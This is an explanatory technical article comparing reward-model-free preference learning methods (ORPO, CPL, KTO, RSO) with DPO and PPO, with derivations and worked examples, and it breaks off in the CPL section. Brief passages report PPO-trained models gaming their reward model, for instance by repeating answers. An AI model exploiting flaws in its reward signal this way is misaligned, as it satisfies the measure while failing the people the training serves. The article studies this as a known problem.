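# Learning from preferences without a reward model: odds-ratio, contrastive, human-aware and rejection-sampling methods compared with DPO and PPO

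## What do these methods remove from RLHF?

Developers first train a large language model on very large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue a prompt in many ways, some useful and some not. In preference learning, which comes later, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to make the preferred kind of response more probable.

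The established technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. It then trains the language model by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. From 2023 on, researchers proposed methods that replace some or all of this with a supervised loss, which is a number computed from labelled examples and reduced by ordinary gradient descent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) became the usual point of comparison.

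Four other methods differ from DPO. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines preference learning with fine-tuning on example responses in one stage. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) makes a different assumption about what human judgements measure. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses marked good or bad. Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) changes which responses it compares during training, and trains a reward model to do so.

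### The RLHF pipeline

The policy is the language model being trained. It defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-copied version of the RLHF pipeline. OpenAI used its three stages, with the help of about 40 contractors, to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

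In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to raise the probability of these responses. A frozen copy of the resulting model later serves as the reference model, π_ref.

**Reward modelling.** Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number r(x, y) in place of a next token. Fitting it requires some assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

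$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of preferring either response, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

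Only differences between rewards enter this loss, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. DPO relies on this property. The fitted reward model is far from exact. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in the training data about 70% of the time.

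**Reinforcement learning.** The last stage trains the policy, starting from the SFT model, to maximise the reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Because the reward model is only accurate for responses like those in its training data, a policy trained without the penalty could move to strange text that happens to score well, or settle on a single high-scoring answer.

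Gradient descent cannot solve this directly. The expectation runs over responses that the policy itself generates, and picking discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives between the reward and the network's weights. Most RLHF work has therefore used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO repeats the following loop:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
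2. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A further network, the critic or value function, estimates the return that the algorithm should have expected. The surplus over that estimate is the advantage, A.
4. An update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits.

The limits come from a clipped objective. Let ρ be the probability of a response (in practice usually of a token) under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO maximises

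$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the probability has grown by 20%, so training on a single batch tends not to move the policy far. The prompts at this stage need no human labels, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000.

The result justified the effort. Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, at the same size of 175 billion parameters, in 85% of comparisons. But the machinery is heavy. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, list four models that the simplest PPO set-up holds in memory:

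- the policy, also called the actor, which PPO trains
- the critic, which PPO trains alongside it and which usually starts as a copy of the reward model
- the reward model, frozen
- the reference model, frozen

According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a model in training needs 18 bytes of memory per parameter and a frozen one needs 2. PPO's four models, if they are the same size, therefore need 40 bytes per parameter, or about 280 GB for a policy of 7 billion parameters. DPO keeps only the policy and the reference model, which need 20 bytes per parameter, or about 140 GB. Of the 20 bytes saved, 18 come from removing the critic and only 2 from removing the reward model. These figures change when the models differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their policy of 175 billion, and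 their critic, initialized from the reward model, also had 6 billion.

Besides using a lot of memory, PPO is slow because it has to generate text throughout training, and its results can be erratic. Models trained with PPO can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. Santacroce and colleagues found that, on questions from the StackExchange forums, these models often learned to repeat their answers.

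### How DPO turns the objective into a supervised loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) kept the KL-penalised objective but removed the reinforcement-learning loop. Its derivation starts from the exact solution of that objective, which earlier work had found.

Take one prompt x and let π be any distribution over responses. With the KL term written out, the objective is to maximise

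$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution π\*, together with the constant Z(x) that makes its probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

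Taking logs of the definition shows that log π_ref + r/β equals log π\* + log Z. Substituting this into the minimisation gives

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\right] - \log Z(x) \;=\; \min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL term matters. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is obtained by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and normalising the results.

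Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.40. A weaker penalty, β = 0.1, raises that probability to 0.9998, and a stronger one, β = 10, lowers it to 0.22.

For a real language model the formula is no use as it stands, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 responses of ten tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

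$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the two-response case with β = 1, log Z is 0.295 and the log-ratios are 0.705 for the better response and −0.295 for the worse. Adding log Z to each log-ratio gives the rewards, 1 and 0. The log-ratios differ by 1, as the rewards do, because log Z is the same for both responses.

The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing except that difference. Putting the expression for r into it therefore makes the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

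$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h^*(y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

What remains is a formula for human choices in terms of two language models. The last step puts the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π\* and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, exactly as the reward-modelling stage fits r:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

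The log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ is the implied reward of a response. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) put it in *KTO*, it measures how much less surprising the response is to the policy than to the reference model, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Rafailov and colleagues include the factor β in the implied reward, but we leave it out of the definition to make it easier to compare methods that scale the log-ratio differently.

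Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent that can be written as a log-ratio. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so they predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy.

A gradient update on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are multiplied by the weight σ(β × (rejected reward − chosen reward)), where the rewards are the ones implied by the policy. This weight is close to 1 when the implied rewards strongly favor the rejected response and close to 0 when they strongly favor the chosen one. In the DPO experiments, training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

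Developers collect preference pairs, ideally sampled from the SFT model, and minimise the DPO loss on them. Often they reuse a public dataset whose SFT model is unavailable. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference model, so that the reference is at least close to the data.

DPO and RLHF are equivalent at the optimum if the policy is flexible enough to reach it and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but the two procedures differ during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's KL constraint as implicit in the reference model. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add that the constraint binds only at the optimal solution, not during training, and they take this to be why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. Their explanation is plausible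 because PPO measures divergence on responses the policy currently generates, whereas DPO computes its log-ratios only on responses in the dataset.

### A worked pair

One invented pair of responses can show how the DPO loss works, and the same numbers can go into the other methods' losses. The chosen response is the longer one.

| Response | Tokens | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Implied reward |
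|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −20 | −24 | 4 |
| Rejected | 10 | −12 | −11 | −1 |

The implied reward is −20 − (−24) = 4 for the chosen response and −12 − (−11) = −1 for the rejected one. Training has made the chosen response about 55 times as probable as it was under the reference model and has cut the rejected response's probability to a little over a third of its reference value.

With β = 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.1 × (4 − (−1)) = 0.5. Read as a reward model, the policy therefore gives a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62 that a person would prefer the chosen response, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The gradient weight has since fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. A larger β would leave little to learn from the same pair. At β = 0.5, the margin is 2.5 and the loss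 is 0.079.

The policy in this example is still about 3,000 (e^8) times more likely to produce the rejected response word for word than the chosen one, down from about 440,000 (e^13) times under the reference model. DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked because it measures change from the reference model. Most of the raw gap comes from length. Per token, the chosen response is more likely, with a mean log-probability of −1.0 compared with −1.2 for the rejected one. A loss that leaves out the reference model needs another way to handle length.

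### Reward model, reinforcement learning, reference model

The reward model, the reinforcement learning loop and the reference model are separate parts of RLHF. The first two are easy to confuse because DPO removes them together.

A method has no reward model if it doesn't train a separate network on preference data to score or rank responses. Such a method can still use reinforcement learning. For example, Rafailov and colleagues used PPO in one test to train a model to write positive film reviews. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so that run didn't need a reward model learned from preferences.

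A method does not use reinforcement learning if it never runs the loop of generating responses, scoring them and updating the policy on the scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops PPO's critic and samples several responses per prompt, but it is still a reinforcement learning algorithm because it keeps this loop. Direct alignment methods are those that train the policy on preference data with a supervised loss and without this loop.

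A method has no reference model if its loss contains no comparison with a frozen copy of the model. A method can avoid keeping a separate copy in memory and still be influenced by the reference model. DPO's responses are fixed in advance, so developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model. PPO cannot do this because it generates new responses during training. Santacroce and colleagues instead saved memory by training only a small set of added weights, known as LoRA, and switching them off whenever the algorithm needed the reference model.

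| Method | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning | Reference model | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pairs or rankings |
| DPO | No | No | Yes | Pairs |
| ORPO | No | No | No | Pairs |
| CPL | No | No | Not in its main loss | Pairs of behaviour sequences |
| KTO | No | No | Yes, in the standard version | Single responses marked good or bad |
| RSO | **Yes** | No | Yes | Pairs, used to train the reward model |

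ORPO removes the most from RLHF. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) add a penalty on rejected responses to the ordinary SFT loss in *ORPO*, which also removes the separate SFT stage. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* groups ORPO with DPO and KTO at 20 bytes per parameter for a policy and a reference model. That is too high for ORPO, which has no reference model. The same accounting gives 18 bytes per parameter, or about 126 GB for 7 billion parameters.

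*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) comes from work on robot control, where a person compares two stretches of behaviour, each lasting many steps. CPL trains the policy directly on these comparisons, without learning a reward or value function. Pretraining the policy to imitate the data is optional, and in the paper's experiments it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

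KTO keeps the same parts of RLHF as DPO but accepts different labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a version without the reference model, which uses less memory but generally performs worse than standard KTO.

RSO removes the reinforcement learning loop and its critic but still trains a reward model. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model with 11 billion parameters to human preferences. They used it to select and label responses from the SFT model, then trained the policy on those responses with a supervised loss. The policy in their main experiments had 770 million parameters. They consider the explicit reward model an advantage over DPO, arguing that learning to judge which of two responses is better is easier than learning to write a good one.

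The methods also differ in where their responses come from, which the table does not show. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides methods into online ones, which update the policy on samples collected during training, and offline ones, which use data gathered beforehand. PPO is online. DPO, ORPO, CPL and KTO are offline in their standard forms. RSO is too, because the new responses it generates all come from the fixed SFT model before policy training begins.

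## How does ORPO learn preferences during supervised fine-tuning?

A side effect of SFT motivated ORPO. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen responses, and was sometimes higher.

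The SFT loss depends only on the probability of each token in the example response. Raising that probability lowers the total probability of all other tokens, without singling out those that make a response worse. The two responses in a preference pair also tend to share a subject, a format and much of their wording, so training a model to produce one usually makes it more likely to produce the other.

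In the standard pipeline, DPO or PPO has to correct this at a later stage. Hong and colleagues instead add a penalty on the rejected response to SFT. They took the idea from unlikelihood training, which reduces repetition by penalising a model for giving high probability to tokens it has just used. Unlikelihood training needs a set of unwanted tokens, whereas ORPO uses the rejected response in each preference pair.

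### The loss and its gradient

ORPO scores a response by its length-normalised probability P, the exponential of its mean log-probability per token. With |y| for the number of tokens, this and the odds are

$$P = \pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}, \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.9 to odds of 9. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the values of the chosen and the rejected response, the loss is

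$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_w + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_w}{\mathrm{odds}_l}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. The second has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss, with log odds in place of rewards, and λ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7B).

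In the worked pair, the mean log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.2 give length-normalised probabilities of 0.368 and 0.301, and odds of 0.582 and 0.431. The log odds ratio is 0.300, which gives an odds-ratio loss of 0.554. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 1.0 + 0.055 = 1.055. The pair counts as correctly ranked under both DPO and ORPO. Under ORPO, this is because the chosen response is more probable per token, regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

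The gradient of the odds-ratio term is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\,\delta\left[\frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_w}{1-P_w} - \frac{\nabla_\theta\log P_l}{1-P_l}\right], \qquad \delta = \left(1+\frac{\mathrm{odds}_w}{\mathrm{odds}_l}\right)^{-1}$$

(The ORPO paper omits the leading minus sign.) The weight δ works like the weight in DPO's gradient, but uses log odds in place of implied rewards. δ is 0.426 in the worked pair.

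The factor 1/(1−P) amplifies the gradient more as P rises, from 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. Hong and colleagues write the opposite, that it amplifies the gradient when P is low. Their next sentence says that the model adapts faster to the chosen responses as their likelihood rises, which fits the factor but not the whole gradient, because δ shrinks as $P_w$ grows. With $P_l$ fixed at 0.301, the combined weight on the chosen response falls from 1 towards 0.431 as $P_w$ goes from 0 to 1.

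For the worked pair, the odds-ratio term pushes the chosen response's mean log-probability up with a weight of 0.673 and the rejected one's down with a weight of 0.609. The SFT term adds 1 to the upward push. At λ = 0.1, the total upward push is 1.067 and the downward push is 0.061, a ratio of about 18. At λ = 1, the ratio is only 2.7.

This fits what Hong and colleagues saw when they varied λ for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. At λ = 0.1, the setting they used for their best models, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones did not become less probable. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less. At 1.0, both became less probable while the gap between them widened. The outcome also depends on the model and the data. With OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, a λ of 1.0 made the rejected responses less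 probable and left the chosen ones about as probable as they would have been after SFT alone. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, Mistral did worse at extraction, mathematics and reasoning with λ = 1.0 than with 0.1, but better at roleplay, the humanities and science questions.

### Why odds and not probabilities?

Hong and colleagues argue that a simpler penalty based on the probability ratio $P_w/P_l$ would suppress rejected responses too strongly while the model is still adapting to the data. They drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratios were spread more widely than the log probability ratios. With the odds ratio, a milder contrast between two probabilities is therefore enough to make the log-sigmoid loss small. In a training run on UltraFeedback, the probability ratio quickly drove the log-probability of rejected responses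 below −4. With the odds ratio and the same hyperparameters, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The comparison measured only log-probabilities, so it does not show which model gave better answers.

The argument depends on length normalisation, because the probability P of a whole response is so close to zero that 1−P is practically 1 and the odds almost equal the probability. For the worked pair, the whole-response log probability ratio is −8, and the log odds ratio differs from it by about six millionths. Averaging over tokens raises the probabilities to 0.368 and 0.301, and the log odds ratio is then 0.300, 50% larger than the log probability ratio of 0.2.

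Even then, a scaling factor can have much the same effect. Multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.5 gives 0.300 for this pair, but Hong and colleagues plotted it only with factors of 0.2 and 1.0. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that when the two responses have similar length-normalised probabilities, ORPO's odds-ratio term is close to a length-normalised DPO loss with no reference model and with 1/(1−$P_l$) in place of β. For the worked pair, this approximation gives a margin of 0.286.

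Later experiments also give little reason to prefer odds. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained models under one protocol, using losses based on odds and losses based on DPO's log-ratio. They found no consistent difference between the two on mathematics problems. On general instructions with Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scored within one percentage point of SimPO, which uses plain length-normalised log-probabilities and a fixed margin.

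### The original experiments

Hong and colleagues ran their controlled comparison on OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which were small even when the paper appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2024. For each dataset, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored ORPO's response higher.

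| Dataset | Model | Against SFT | Against SFT + DPO | Against SFT + PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | OPT-125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF | OPT-350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | OPT-1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | OPT-1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

On both datasets, ORPO did worse than DPO at the smallest model size and better at the largest. Hong and colleagues interpret this as an advantage that grows with scale, but three sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The training budgets also differed, with ORPO running for up to 10 epochs (passes through the data) and DPO for up to three after one epoch of SFT. For both methods, the researchers selected the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. They kept DPO's β at 0.1 throughout, although its best value varies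 by task.

ORPO's wins over PPO are harder to interpret. PPO trained against a reward model with 350 million parameters, while the reward model used as the judge had 1.3 billion. A policy that had learned to exploit the smaller model's errors would score lower with the larger one, so the result may reflect PPO's reward model more than the algorithm.

Hong and colleagues tested larger models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4. Mistral 7B, trained with ORPO on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, won 12.20% of these comparisons. Zephyr-β, a version of the same base model trained with SFT and DPO, won 10.99%. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the difference could be due to chance. Phi-2 won 6.35% with ORPO and 0.78% with SFT followed by DPO. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with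 DPO, they could not evaluate its outputs. They count this in ORPO's favour, but it could equally mean that their DPO baseline was badly tuned.

Models trained with ORPO gave less varied answers to the same prompt than models trained with DPO. Hong and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) were. For Phi-2, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. For Llama-2, the values were 0.90 and 0.89. Phi-2's answers to different prompts were less similar with ORPO (0.52) than with DPO (0.60). The model apparently concentrated its probability on fewer answers that were more specific to the prompt.

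### The likelihood term inside the odds ratio

ORPO's loss has an explicit SFT term, but Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the odds-ratio term already contains one. The sigmoid of a log odds ratio is $\mathrm{odds}_w/(\mathrm{odds}_w+\mathrm{odds}_l)$. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by $(1-P_w)(1-P_l)$ and taking the negative log gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\log P_w \;-\; \log(1-P_l) \;+\; \log D, \qquad D = P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)$$

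For the worked pair, the three terms are 1.000, 0.358 and −0.804, which sum to 0.554 as before. The first term is the SFT loss, so the SFT loss has a total weight of 1 + λ in the full ORPO loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore suggest that the separate SFT term may be redundant.

The algebra alone doesn't settle this, because D also depends on $P_w$, and in the worked pair its term cancels about a third of the upward push on the chosen response. A plain probability ratio splits in the same way, since $-\log[P_w/(P_w+P_l)]$ equals $-\log P_w + \log(P_w+P_l)$. The whole odds-ratio term depends only on the gap in log odds between the two responses, so it can shrink even while both become less probable.

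Leaving out log D turns the pairwise loss into a pointwise one. This is the preference term of aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), a method that Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, proposed as an improvement on ORPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log P_w + \lambda\big[-\log P_w - \log(1-P_l)\big]$$

The bracketed expression is the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, with the chosen response labeled "yes" and the rejected one "no". D is at most 1, so log D is at most 0, and ASFT's loss is therefore an upper bound on ORPO's.

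Wang and colleagues argue that losses built on the Bradley-Terry model lower the probability of rejected responses faster than they raise that of chosen ones. They base this on the loss's derivative with respect to each probability, which is larger for the rejected response by a factor of $P_w/P_l$. The imbalance disappears for a Bradley-Terry loss on the log probability ratio if we differentiate with respect to log-probabilities instead, since the loss then pushes equally hard in both directions. Measured the same way, ASFT's preference term pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 1, however well the model already ranks the pair. It pushes the rejected one down with a weight equal to its odds, which is 0.431 in the worked pair.

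Wang and colleagues tested ASFT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, ASFT won 32.5% of comparisons against a fixed GPT-4 baseline, compared with 31.8% for DPO and 28.4% for ORPO. The lead over DPO amounts to three or four prompts. Meta had already tuned this model to follow instructions, so the experiment does not show whether ASFT can replace a separate SFT stage.

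### Splitting ORPO into two stages

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether ORPO and ASFT benefit from combining SFT with preference learning. They trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in three ways:

- with the original loss, in one stage
- with SFT on the chosen responses, followed by the original loss
- with SFT on the chosen responses, followed by the preference term alone

They tuned the learning rate for each and allowed the one-stage runs up to two epochs to keep the training budgets similar. The table gives win rates as percentages. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

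| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | ORPO, with SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| After SFT | ORPO, with SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Pretrained | ASFT, with SFT term | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ASFT, with SFT term | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

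Splitting the stages raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO. The gain depended on removing the SFT term from the second-stage loss, because ORPO scored only 13.4% after SFT when the loss kept that term. Removing it may have helped by balancing the gradient. At λ = 1, the best value in the one-stage runs, the full loss pushes the chosen response in the worked pair up 2.7 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. Without the SFT term, the two pushes are nearly equal.

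Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added an SFT term to length-normalised DPO. Their Llama-3-8B-Instruct model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but by less than one point with Llama-3-70B. In a footnote, *SimPO* (2024) reported that ORPO did better from an SFT checkpoint than from a pretrained model, even with its original loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not find this advantage. The difference may come from the data, because SimPO's SFT stage used an additional conversation dataset, UltraChat, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used only UltraFeedback for this test.

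### Adding a temperature

DPO has a parameter β inside the sigmoid, and the original ORPO does not. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one to ORPO's preference term, and scaled the log odds in ASFT in the same way:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_w}{\mathrm{odds}_l}\right)$$

Setting β = 1 gives the original term. This β differs from λ, which only weights the preference term against the SFT term, although some software calls λ "beta". A lower β makes the gradient weight fade more slowly as the model learns to rank a pair. For example, when the log odds ratio is 3, the weight is 9% of its value at a log odds ratio of zero if β = 1, but 71% if β = 0.2.

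The researchers compared the best β with β = 1 in two settings, both with a separate SFT stage. When Llama 3.2 3B summarized Reddit posts, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points, to 90.2%, and ASFT's by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, with SFT on UltraChat and preference training on UltraFeedback, tuning β added 3.5 points to ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score and 8.3 to ASFT's. Much of ASFT's weakness at β = 1 therefore came from a missing hyperparameter. The best β for both methods was below 1 in every setting but varied widely. For ORPO, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 on summaries and general instructions, and was 0.005 or less on mathematics problems.

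The stronger version of ORPO still needs no reference model, but it adds a separate SFT stage, so it loses the method's original appeal of training in a single stage. The SFT stage can be short. When Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data for Llama 3.1 8B, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5 to 10% of UltraChat, or about 10,000 to 20,000 conversations. With less data, DPO, which uses a reference model, did better than ORPO.

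## How does contrastive preference learning use regret in place of reward?

CPL learns from comparisons between segments, short stretches of behaviour that can stop well before a robot finishes its task, whereas DPO and ORPO learn from comparisons between complete responses. Preferences between segments are harder to interpret, because a person might add up what the robot achieved during each segment or judge how well it acted from where it started. CPL assumes people do the second, which allows it to work without a reward model.

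### Summed reward and regret

At each step of a control task, the robot is in a state s, takes an action a with probability π(a|s) and receives a reward r(s, a). A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it, and put this sum into the Bradley-Terry model.

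Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. Let V\*(s) be the discounted reward that the best policy can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) the same quantity when the first action is a. Then

$$\mathrm{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) = -A^*(s,a)$$

where A\* is the optimal advantage. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and the chance of preferring one segment is the logistic function of the other's regret minus its own.

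Suppose a robot in a corridor is three steps from a goal. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward, and γ = 0.9. The reward arrives on the third step, so V\* is 0.9² = 0.81. A step towards the goal preserves this value, so its regret is 0. A step away leaves the robot four steps from the goal, where the best achievable value is 0.729. Discounting that by one more step gives 0.656, so the regret is 0.81 − 0.656 = 0.154. Both steps earn a reward of 0, so the partial-return model predicts an even split between them. The regret model predicts that people choose the step towards the goal 54% of the time, or 82% if reaching the goal is worth 10.

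The two models can also give opposite rankings. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return but also the higher regret. The models can differ too when luck affects the outcome, since buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high return but was still a poor decision.

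Knox and colleagues also argue that some differences between reward functions show up in preferences based on regret but not in those based on partial return. In a game where every step gives a reward of −1 until the player reaches a goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, the best policy is to stay away from the goal for as long as possible. The gap in partial return between two segments of equal length doesn't change, so preferences based on partial return are the same in both games. Preferences based on regret can differ because the best actions have changed. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences are always enough to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies.

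### From regret to a loss on the policy

One could fit an advantage function to the preferences and then extract a policy from it. However, not every function is a valid optimal advantage, and enforcing the condition that makes it one is impractical for a large network. Hejna and colleagues avoid the problem by working in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the usual objective:

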